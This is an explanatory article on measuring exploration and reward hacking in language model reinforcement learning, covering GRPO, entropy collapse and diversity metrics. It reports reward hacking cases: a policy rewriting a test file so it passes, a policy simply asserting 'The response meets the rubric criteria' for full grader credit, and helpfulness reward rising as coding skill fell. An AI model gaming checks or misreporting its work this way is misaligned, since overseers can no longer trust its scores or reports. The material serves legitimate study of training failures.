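# Measuring exploration and reward hacking in language model reinforcement learning

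## What exploration and reward hacking mean when a language model is trained by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, mainly to improve its reasoning, coding and usefulness to people. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. The model builds an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A *rollout* is one complete answer, or one complete sequence of actions if the model is operating a computer.

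The policy learns from its own attempts, so it improves only if it happens to produce a good answer and that answer gets a high score. Either condition can fail, because the policy may settle into one way of answering and stop producing others, or it may learn to score well without doing the task.

### One training step

The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which the Chinese company DeepSeek later used at scale for its reasoning model R1. In each step the trainer takes a question and samples a *group* of rollouts from the current policy: 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each rollout gets a score. The algorithm then turns the scores into *advantages*, which express how much better or worse each rollout did than the rest of its group:

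$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one. When only the finished answer gets a score, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so training also reinforces bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer by luck.

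Suppose four rollouts on a maths problem score 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rollouts are scored only as right or wrong, the advantage of a correct rollout is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right rollouts. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, provided they are sampled at all. In a group of sixteen, a correct rollout has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one, but only 0.26 if fifteen are correct.

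If all four scores are 0, or all four are 1, every score equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations set the advantage to zero to avoid dividing by it. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the objective is then constant, so it provides no gradient for updating the parameters.

Groups with identical scores are common. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts has identical scores with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, or 32% for $p = 0.25$ and groups of four. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school maths. They found that 69.25% gave no learning signal, with 54.75% all wrong and 14.50% all right. This share is higher than the formula gives because prompts vary in difficulty,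 and the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves many of them. The log covers a single run with small groups. Increasing the group size from four rollouts to eight raised final accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses another repair: it discards prompts whose rollouts all receive the same score and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Nie and colleagues instead replaced the group average with a fixed reference point, so that a correct rollout always counts +1 and a wrong one −1. Even an all-wrong group then makes the policy less likely to repeat those rollouts, and accuracy with groups of four reached 73.8%. Identical scores are therefore useless because of the comparison with the group average, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

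### Exploration

*Exploration* means trying approaches the policy does not already favour, so that training can find better ones and reinforce them. Its counterpart, *exploitation*, means doing more of what already scores well. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which too much exploration delays convergence and too little can leave the policy stuck with a method that is better than similar ones but poor overall.

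In plain GRPO, exploration comes only from the randomness of sampling, so an approach that never appears in a rollout cannot receive a positive advantage. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) gives the chance of missing a response in all $N$ samples as $(1-q)^N$, where $q$ is the response's probability. If the policy answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 128 rollouts will contain no correct answer about 98.7% of the time.

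Training makes the successes that do turn up more common, which can crowd out the rest. When Kim and Barke trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems it rarely solved, ordinary training collapsed towards the few problems where it already had some success. GRPO's clipping rule adds to the imbalance by limiting how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, usually to a 20% change. *DAPO* points out that a token at probability 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. In the project's early runs, the answers within some groups became nearly identical, so it raised the upper limit to 28%.

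To measure exploration directly, a developer would need a list of the possible approaches to a problem to compare with the ones the policy had tried, and no such list exists. A competition problem may have three textbook solutions and an unknown number of others that nobody has written down. For a request like "write a short story", it is hard to say what the list would contain.

Distinct approaches are also hard to count. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct four times for one shop to try for a leather wallet, and it answered "Amazon" every time. After training that rewarded variety as well as quality, the four answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with a different justification the second time. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct, which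 makes four approaches, but someone who cared only about the recommendation would count three. The problem is worse in mathematics, where two solutions with no sentence in common may use the same algebra and two that look alike may differ in the one step that matters.

Every measure of exploration is therefore a proxy. Deng and colleagues use two common ones, pass@k (the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct) and entropy (how spread out the policy's probabilities are). Other researchers count repeated phrases or compare meanings. A measure of variety within each prompt can miss template collapse, in which a policy varies its reasoning across samples for the same prompt but gives much the same reasoning to every prompt.

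### Where the score comes from

The score used in training is a *proxy reward*: it stands in for the quality the developers want. There are three main sources.

When answers can be checked automatically, a program checks the model's final answer to a maths problem against the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends such rule-based checks wherever they apply, on the grounds that they resist manipulation.

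**Learned reward models.** For requests without a checkable answer, developers can train a separate model to predict which answers a judge would prefer. The helpfulness model in *DeepSeek-R1* learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model as the judge.

**Model graders with rubrics.** Here a language model reads the answer alongside a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt, and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, compute the reward as

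$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $g_j$ is 1 if the grader judges it met and 0 otherwise. One of their prompts asks how the pH of water depends on temperature. Its criteria include 10 points for stating that pure water is not always at pH 7, 9 for mentioning that the ionization of water absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with its temperature. If those three were the whole rubric, an answer that met the 10-point and 4-point criteria would score 14/23, or 0.61. Criteria with negative weights penalise faults, so a bad enough answer can score below zero.

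### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. When it happens during training, the proxy reward rises while true quality stays flat or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) states as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot's owner wants three rooms clean and values them equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward,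 so improving the proxy score can make the result worse. The paper also proves that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant, so practically any proxy is hackable in this sense. The theorem does not establish whether a given training run will reach the policies where the two rewards diverge, and that has to be measured.

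*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy is hacking only if its true reward falls below that of a baseline policy. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed, and self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps so that the motorway flows freely, which is worse overall than ordinary human driving. For someone monitoring a run, the looser definition is more useful because it lets them identify hacking before the model becomes worse than it was at the start.

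All three sources of reward are open to hacking, including unit tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is an environment in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file holds the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True". The true reward, which is hidden from the model, is 1 only if the arithmetic is right and uses the permitted numbers. Since the model can also edit the test file, it can score 1 on the proxy reward and 0 on the true reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that a model trained on the proxy reward quickly abandoned the arithmetic and rewrote the test. The loophole was deliberate, so the experiment shows what a policy does with a loophole but is little evidence of how common loopholes are. It also shows that DeepSeek's confidence in rules is justified only while the policy cannot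 alter the checker.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives an example of reward hacking with a learned reward model. As training against the helpfulness model went on, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, declined. The decline is indirect evidence of reward hacking, because the helpfulness model was not built to judge competitive programming. Still, it led DeepSeek to use preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

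The rubric example is the most blatant. Wang and colleagues asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a standard result in statistical physics, under an added constraint. One trained policy described a derivation, asserted that it was factual and clearly labelled, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this response 1.000, but gave only 0.648 to a differently trained policy that wrote out actual formulas. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses for claims of this kind.

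Grading can fail because the grader is biased or because the rubric is incomplete, and the two problems need different fixes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and treats hacking as growth in the bias term. If a grader gives credit for unsupported claims, for example, a better grader would help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trained model beat its starting version when strong graders applied the rubric, but lost to it when graders of the same class judged overall quality without a rubric. The model had met the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric omitted, such as concision and factual precision.

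Hacking is also a matter of degree. *SeekJudge* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer. Over 75 steps, the pass rate according to one model grader rose by 30.1 points, while the pass rate according to a rule-based check of the same rollouts rose by 5.1. The agents improved, but only by about a sixth as much as the training score suggested.

### The drift penalty and the entropy bonus

Developers often add terms to the objective that have nothing to do with whether an answer is good. The most common is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The policy then maximises

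$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the expected reward and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. GRPO estimates it token by token as $x - \ln x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference probability divided by the current one. A token whose probability has not changed costs nothing, one that has become twice as likely costs 0.19, and one ten times as likely costs 1.40, all multiplied by $\beta$. In a group with identical scores, this penalty is the only force left.

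The penalty discourages strange, high-scoring text, but it discourages strange and excellent solutions just as much. *Right in the Right Way* found that strengthening it kept outputs closer to human ones and limited the gain in reward. Papers vary widely in how they use the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which limits how fast the model drifts more than how far. *DAPO* drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that dropping it raises the risk of incoherent or irrelevant output.

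An *entropy bonus* has the opposite effect, because it rewards the policy for spreading probability across more tokens. The entropy at each token is $-\sum p \ln p$, summed over the possible next tokens. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. The trainer adds a small multiple of the average entropy to the objective, so a policy that grows too certain gets a smaller bonus. The weakness is that the bonus rewards any spread, whether or not it is useful. Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and a policy like that produces gibberish.

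### Two questions during a run

During a run, a developer mostly sees a rising score. The score can rise because training is succeeding, because the policy has settled on one mediocre method and is getting more consistent at it, or because the policy has learned to edit the tests. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to keep checking whether the policy is still exploring and whether the score still reflects performance on the intended task.

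Exploration and reward hacking affect each other. A policy finds both better solutions and flaws in the grader by exploring. Once every rollout in a group exploits the same flaw and receives full reward, all the advantages are zero, so the reward provides no training signal against the exploit.

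## Counting repeated words and templates in a batch of answers

The least compute-intensive way to check whether a policy is still exploring is to count how much wording its rollouts share. This requires no answer key or second model, so a developer can do it for every batch during training. But shared wording is an unreliable sign that rollouts take the same approach.

### Distinct-n on three small batches

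The most common count is *distinct-n*, which dates from work on conversation models in 2015. An *n-gram* is a sequence of $n$ neighbouring words, and

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the batch}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in the batch}}$$

A score of 1 means that no sequence occurs twice, and a score near 0 means that the batch is highly repetitive.

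Suppose a prompt asks for 48 + 27, and three policies each give three answers. Each answer below has ten words, counting numbers and plus signs as words and ignoring punctuation and capitalization.

| Batch | Answers |
|---|---|
| One method, three phrasings | The tens make 60, the ones make 15, total 75. / Add the tens, add the ones, and you get 75. / Summing the tens and then the ones gives us 75. |
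| Three methods, one template | The answer is 75 because 60 + 15 is 75. / The answer is 75 because 50 + 25 is 75. / The answer is 75 because 68 + 7 is 75. |
| Random words | Lamp seven river under cough blue ticket often marble sing. / Window eat slowly copper nine the goat paper loud Tuesday. / Button because wet ladder forget onion green if violin march. |

The second batch contains three different methods. The first answer adds the tens and the ones separately, the second moves 2 from 27 to 48 to make round numbers, and the third adds 20 to 48 and then adds 7.

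Each ten-word answer has nine pairs of neighbouring words, so each batch of three answers has 27 pairs. In the first batch, "the tens" and "the ones" each occur three times and "add the" occurs twice, which leaves 22 different pairs and a distinct-2 of 22/27, or 0.81. In the second, "the answer", "answer is" and "75 because" each occur three times and "is 75" occurs six times, which leaves 16 different pairs and a distinct-2 of 16/27, or 0.59. No pair repeats in the random batch, so its distinct-2 is 1.00.

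The batch with no method scores highest and the batch with the most methods scores lowest, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking a developer wants. The example is contrived, but any policy that has learned a fixed answer format will write like the second batch.

### Overlap between answers, and compression

Other measures compare the answers with one another. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, define *self-BLEU* for $N$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_N$ to one prompt as

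$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(o_i, \{o_j\}_{j\neq i})$$

BLEU was developed for machine translation, to compare a translation with reference translations. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, it computes the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the references. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalises texts that are too short. Self-BLEU uses the other answers as the references, so a high value means low variety. If only pairs ($n = 2$) are counted, each answer in the template batch shares 5 of its 9 pairs with the others, each answer in the phrasing batch shares 2 of 9, and the random answers share none.

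The full self-BLEU score is a geometric mean, so it is zero if any one of its terms is zero. The three phrasings share no sequence of three or four words, so without a correction they would score zero, the same as random words. Chen and colleagues use *smoothing*, which replaces zero counts with small positive values. Two papers that use different smoothing methods will report different scores for the same text.

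*Self-ROUGE-L* works the same way but replaces BLEU with a score based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words and the texts have $a$ and $b$ words, the usual score is $2L/(a+b)$. Any two answers in the template batch share "the answer is 75 because + is 75", which is eight words out of ten and gives 0.80. Any two phrasings share only "the tens the ones 75", which gives 0.50.

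Chen and colleagues report both measures as 1 minus the score, so that higher means more varied. On that scale the three batches come out in the same order every time:

| Batch | Methods | Distinct-2 | 1 − self-BLEU (pairs only) | 1 − self-ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method, three phrasings | 1 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Three methods, one template | 3 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Random words | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

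Agreement among these measures is therefore weak confirmation, because they all respond to the same shared wording.

A *compression ratio* also measures repetition. The developer joins all the answers into one file, compresses it with a standard program such as gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so a repetitive batch shrinks more and gets a higher ratio. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) applied this to the sequence of parts of speech in texts by OLMo-7B, an open model. When the model wrote open-ended text with its default random sampling, the ratio was 5.81. With the randomness switched off, it was 702.8, as one would expect if the model wrote the same thing over and over.

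The gzip compression ratio is quick to compute on a large batch, but gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes. That is roughly 8,000 tokens of English, about the length of one long reasoning rollout, so gzip can miss the repetition between two nearly identical rollouts placed end to end. In very short batches, gzip's fixed overhead outweighs any saving from repetition.

### Choices that change the number

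The choice of $n$ affects the scores in the small example. With four-word sequences instead of pairs, the phrasing batch and the random batch both score 1.00, and the template batch rises to 17/21, or 0.81. Longer sequences are good for detecting copied passages but poor for distinguishing a paraphrase from nonsense.

The rule for splitting text into words also affects distinct-2. If the program discards plus signs, the template batch's score drops from 0.59 to 0.54, while the other two batches' scores don't change. Mathematical text is full of symbols and numbers, so this choice affects it more than it affects ordinary prose.

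Length has a larger effect. Imagine a writer who picks every word at random from $V$ equally likely words. The chance that a given word never turns up in $C$ picks is $((V-1)/V)^C$, so the expected number of different words is

$$V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]$$

For a vocabulary of 1,000 words, that gives about 95 different words in a text of 100 words, 632 in a text of 1,000 and nearly all 1,000 in a text of 10,000. Distinct-1 falls from 0.95 to 0.63 to 0.10, although the writer's habits have not changed. It falls because every word increases the denominator, including repeated words that leave the numerator unchanged. Reasoning models often write longer answers as training goes on, so distinct-n can fall during a run without any loss of variety. It can also rise because the policy has started to abandon problems early, which makes its answers shorter.

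Siyang Liu, Sahand Sabour and colleagues proposed a correction in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022). Their *expectation-adjusted distinct* (EAD) divides the number of different words, $N$, by the number that random picking would produce:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

The random writer now has an EAD of about 1 at every length. With the same 1,000-word vocabulary, a 1,000-word text that uses 316 different words has a distinct-1 of 0.32 and an EAD of 0.50.

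The correction assumes that all words are equally likely. In real text, a few words like "the" appear far more often than others, so the corrected score still depends somewhat on length. It also depends on the vocabulary size the developer enters. The formula is nearly useless for word pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs, so 100,000 random pairs would include about 99,998 different ones, and dividing by that number gives almost the same score as plain distinct-2. A cruder method is to cut every answer to the same length before counting, but this ignores the rest of the longer answers. Neither method would help with the three batches above, which are already equal in length.

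The number of samples affects distinct-n in the same way as length, because adding rollouts also adds words. A distinct-2 score from 8 rollouts per prompt is therefore not comparable with one from 32. Self-BLEU also depends on the number of rollouts, because each extra rollout is another reference in which a phrase might appear.

The developer must also decide whether to count within each prompt and average the results, or to pool the rollouts for all prompts and count once. Suppose there are four prompts with four rollouts each, and every rollout is a sentence with ten pairs. One policy, an extreme case of template collapse, gives the same four different sentences to every prompt. Its distinct-2 is 1.00 within each prompt, but pooling gives 40 different pairs out of 160, or 0.25. Another policy has stopped varying its answers to each prompt. It has a different sentence for each prompt and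 repeats it four times, so it scores 0.25 both within each prompt and when pooled. Reporting both scores distinguishes the two policies, which the pooled score alone does not.

### Templates, openings and named styles

Counting exact words doesn't detect sentence patterns that are repeated with different words. Shaib and colleagues call such a pattern a *syntactic template*, meaning a sequence of parts of speech that recurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts. In their example, the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun fits both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a".

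A program labels each word with one of 36 parts of speech, counts every sequence of four to eight labels, and keeps the 100 most frequent as templates. The *template rate* is the share of texts that contain at least one template. *Templates per token* is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words, which corrects for longer texts having more chances to contain a template.

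Shaib and colleagues then varied the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's sampling is. This barely changed how often OLMo-7B's summaries of film reviews contained a template of six labels. The rate was 97.0% with the randomness switched off and between 95.8% and 97.8% under nine random settings. Open-ended writing had a lower rate, averaging about 74% when sampling was random.

For someone monitoring reinforcement learning, where the templates come from matters more than how many there are. Shaib and colleagues found that 76% of the templates in model-written text also appear in the pretraining data, and that OLMo had picked up its templates by its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens. A high template rate is therefore normal before reinforcement learning begins, so a developer has to compare the policy with its own starting point. A rate of 97% also leaves almost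 no room for an increase, which makes templates per token the better statistic to follow. Because every batch has its own top 100 templates, it makes sense to fix the list at the start of the run.

Shared openings are simpler to count. The developer takes the first few words of every rollout for a prompt and records how many different openings there are and how common the most frequent one is. An opening often commits a solution to a method, so this count gives some indication of how varied the approaches are. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show a geometry problem for which a conventionally trained model began all three displayed solutions with either "Constructing the Voronoi diagram" or "Understanding the geometry". All three went through nearly the same steps to the same wrong answer, 1/4. A second model,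 trained with an extra term that pushes the policy away from its own previous version, opened one solution with coordinates, one with regions and one with bisectors, and one of the three reached the correct answer, 1/2. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the method. In the template batch above, however, all three answers open with the same five words and then use different methods.

The most direct method is to count how often each solution style appears, which requires the developer to know the styles in advance. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a model that used five known styles to write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, sampled it 32 times per question and identified each answer's style from its opening. Answers whose opening fitted none of the five styles, for instance because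 it combined several of them, were labelled "Others".

Before training, the model produced all five styles. After GRPO with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, most answers were in a single style. With a different version of the penalty, the model lost far less of its variety.

The two penalties differ in which model's probabilities they average over. The usual one, the *reverse* KL divergence, averages over the trained policy, so a style that the policy has dropped adds little to the penalty. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the reference model, so every style the reference would have used still counts. Suppose the reference uses each of five styles 20% of the time, and training leaves one style dominant and the other four at 1% each. The reverse penalty is then 1.39 and the forward penalty 2.08. If the four styles shrink further, to 0.01% each, the reverse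 penalty rises only to 1.61, close to its maximum in this example, so eliminating a style that is already rare barely increases the usual penalty. The forward penalty rises to 5.76 and has no maximum.

The experiment is the clearest demonstration that reinforcement learning can discard known ways of answering, because the full list of styles was known from the start. As a measure of exploration, it has limits. Answers with different openings may contain the same query, so five styles may not mean five different queries. Because "Others" counts as a style, a policy's style count can rise just because its openings become muddled. Thirty-two samples also cannot show that a style is permanently lost, since a style with a probability of 1% will be absent from 72% of sets that size.

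A model that loses styles doesn't necessarily solve fewer problems. In the paper's main SQL experiments, which used an ordinary Llama model, Li, Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one of 16 answers was correct. On the benchmark whose training questions they had used, the model scored 71.8% with the reverse penalty and 71.6% with the forward penalty, both below the untrained model's 75.0%. On a second benchmark, it scored 80.6% with the reverse penalty and 85.7% with the forward penalty. If the reverse penalty narrowed this model's style as it did the other model's, the narrowing made no difference on the first benchmark.

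### From varied wording to exploration

Papers on reinforcement learning often present word counts as evidence about exploration. Li, Zhuang and colleagues, for example, report distinct-4 under the heading "Effectiveness of Exploration". Adding their extra term to GRPO raised distinct-4 from 0.20 to 0.40 on competition maths problems and from 0.28 to 0.51 on grade-school ones. Accuracy, measured with a separate reward model picking the best of ten answers, rose much less, from 78.4% to 79.1% on the competition problems and from 88.3% to 90.5% on the grade-school ones.

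Chen and colleagues make a more careful case for their method, which rewards correct answers that differ in meaning from the other correct answers in the group. They compare it with earlier methods on five measures: distinct-1, self-BLEU, self-ROUGE-L, a language model's rating of how varied the solutions are, and pass@16. They treat the first three, which are word-based, as signs of less surface repetition and rely on the other two for variety of reasoning. All five improved, so a change in wording alone is an unlikely explanation.

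A higher distinct-n is evidence of more exploration only if different wording reflects different approaches and at least some of those approaches could work. Even then, it is not enough, because distinct-n compares the rollouts only with one another, not with what the policy already favoured. For example, a policy that rotates evenly among five familiar methods can score well without trying anything new.

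Li, Zhuang and colleagues' own results show that distinct-4 is only loosely related to accuracy. When they increased the strength of their extra term from zero to its highest setting on the competition problems, distinct-4 rose at every step, from 0.21 to 0.43. Best-of-ten accuracy began at 78.9%, peaked at 79.5% with the weakest non-zero setting and ended at 77.8%, so the most varied policy was also the least accurate. The fall from the peak is well beyond the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points in their other runs on these problems. Plain GRPO also had a much lower distinct-4 than a method that learns from pairs of right and wrong answers (0.20 against 0.36), but was about a point more accurate.

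Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, offer an explanation for the gap. They treat an answer as an *intent*, meaning the idea behind it, plus a phrasing, and split the entropy of the answers accordingly:

$$H(r) = H(i) + H(r \mid i) - H(i \mid r)$$

Here $H(r)$ is the entropy of the answers, $H(i)$ that of the ideas, $H(r \mid i)$ the variety of phrasing once the idea is fixed, and $H(i \mid r)$ the uncertainty about the idea that remains after reading the answer. In both the phrasing batch and the template batch above, the policy chooses among three answers, so $H(r)$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, if they are equally likely. This entropy comes entirely from $H(r \mid i)$ in the phrasing batch and entirely from $H(i)$ in the template batch. A developer who wants exploration cares about $H(i)$, which word counts cannot isolate.

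Raising the temperature increases both kinds of variety, but Ahmed and colleagues argue that the change is mostly in phrasing. They instead have the model write a short statement of its approach at a high temperature, then write the answer at a lower one. On 182 competitive programming problems, this method solved 55 within ten attempts, compared with 48 for ordinary sampling and 51 for a method that adjusts randomness token by token. On the first attempt, it solved 30 problems, while the other two methods each solved 34. These results fit the idea that the new method spreads its attempts over more approaches, although the differences are only a handful of problems.

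Tests against human judgement support the same conclusion. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2021), Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant tested diversity measures on sets of texts whose variety they controlled. They generated some sets with a model at different temperatures, and for others they asked people to write responses with either high or low variety of content, while varying the wording in both cases. Scores based on shared n-grams tracked temperature well, but human raters judged variety of content substantially better than every automatic measure. Tevet and Berant also concluded that settings such as temperature mostly change the form of a text, not its meaning. A score's ability to track temperature is therefore weak evidence that it can measure exploration.

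Liu, Sabour and colleagues later tested their length-adjusted score on conversational replies and found that it matched human ratings better than plain distinct-n did. Correcting for length is therefore worthwhile, but it does not address the difference between form and content. Both studies used short texts such as replies and stories, so they are a poor guide to reasoning rollouts, which can run to thousands of words.

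## Measuring exploration by probabilities, solved problems and meaning

Word counts use only the text of the rollouts. A developer can also measure exploration using the probabilities the policy assigned to tokens while writing the rollouts, the record of which problems it solved, or another model's judgement of which answers mean the same thing.

### Token entropy

A rollout's *token entropy*, which the entropy bonus rewards, is the average entropy of the next-token choices at its $T$ positions:

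$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. The developer averages $H$ over the rollouts in each training batch and logs one number per step. This adds almost no computation, because training already requires the probabilities.

The exponential $e^H$ is easier to interpret, since it gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 0.366 before training, equivalent to a choice among 1.44 tokens, to 0.118 after ordinary GRPO, or 1.13 tokens.

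Values are this low because the policy is nearly certain of most tokens, so the average doesn't show where the real choices are. Suppose a ten-token rollout has nine 99-to-1 choices and one even choice between two methods. Its average entropy is 0.12, but a rollout with ten slightly uncertain choices of wording could also have that average.

The evidence for treating entropy as a sign of exploration comes from where entropy is high. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", during self-checks, and in rarely tried solutions. But the most uncertain tokens don't always mark separate choices. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), whose method starts new attempts partway through old ones, found that the highest-entropy tokens cluster in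 a narrow stretch of the rollout. Forcing the starting points apart by 10% of the rollout's length raised the pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3.

### Entropy collapse

Token entropy usually falls quickly during reinforcement learning, and researchers call a fall to near zero *entropy collapse*. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or a drift penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

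They found that one curve fitted the relation between entropy and validation accuracy $R$ in all their runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, accuracy is 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so accuracy can't exceed $b - a$. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 points in maths and 1.2 in coding.

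The fitted law is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't establish that a policy must give up entropy to become more accurate. Two quantities that change fast and then level off will often fit a smooth curve. Jin and colleagues tested whether the trade-off is necessary by adding an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting value. Entropy then stayed near that value, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus. The fitted law therefore describes runs in which nobody controls entropy. Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal, because researchers who used other models or data not generated by the current policy saw different patterns.

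The cause of the fall is better established. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. If training raises the likely token to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20, but if training raises the unlikely token to 0.2, entropy rises to 0.50. In general, a small update changes the entropy at a given position by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\ln p(v),\ \Delta z(v)\big)$$

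where $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in token $v$'s *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Entropy falls when the tokens that gain most were already likely. This covariance stayed mostly positive in Cui and colleagues' runs. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, later checked the approximation between successive saved checkpoints, and it gave the right direction of change in 42 of 44 cases. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop: a policy with lower entropy explores less and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours.

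Jin and colleagues found several settings that affect how fast entropy falls. Updating the parameters four times per batch instead of once reduced the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Training on 616 problems from a few clusters of similar ones, instead of about 17,000 varied problems, reduced it to 0.024. The higher upper clipping limit from *DAPO* slowed the fall, leaving entropy at 0.54.

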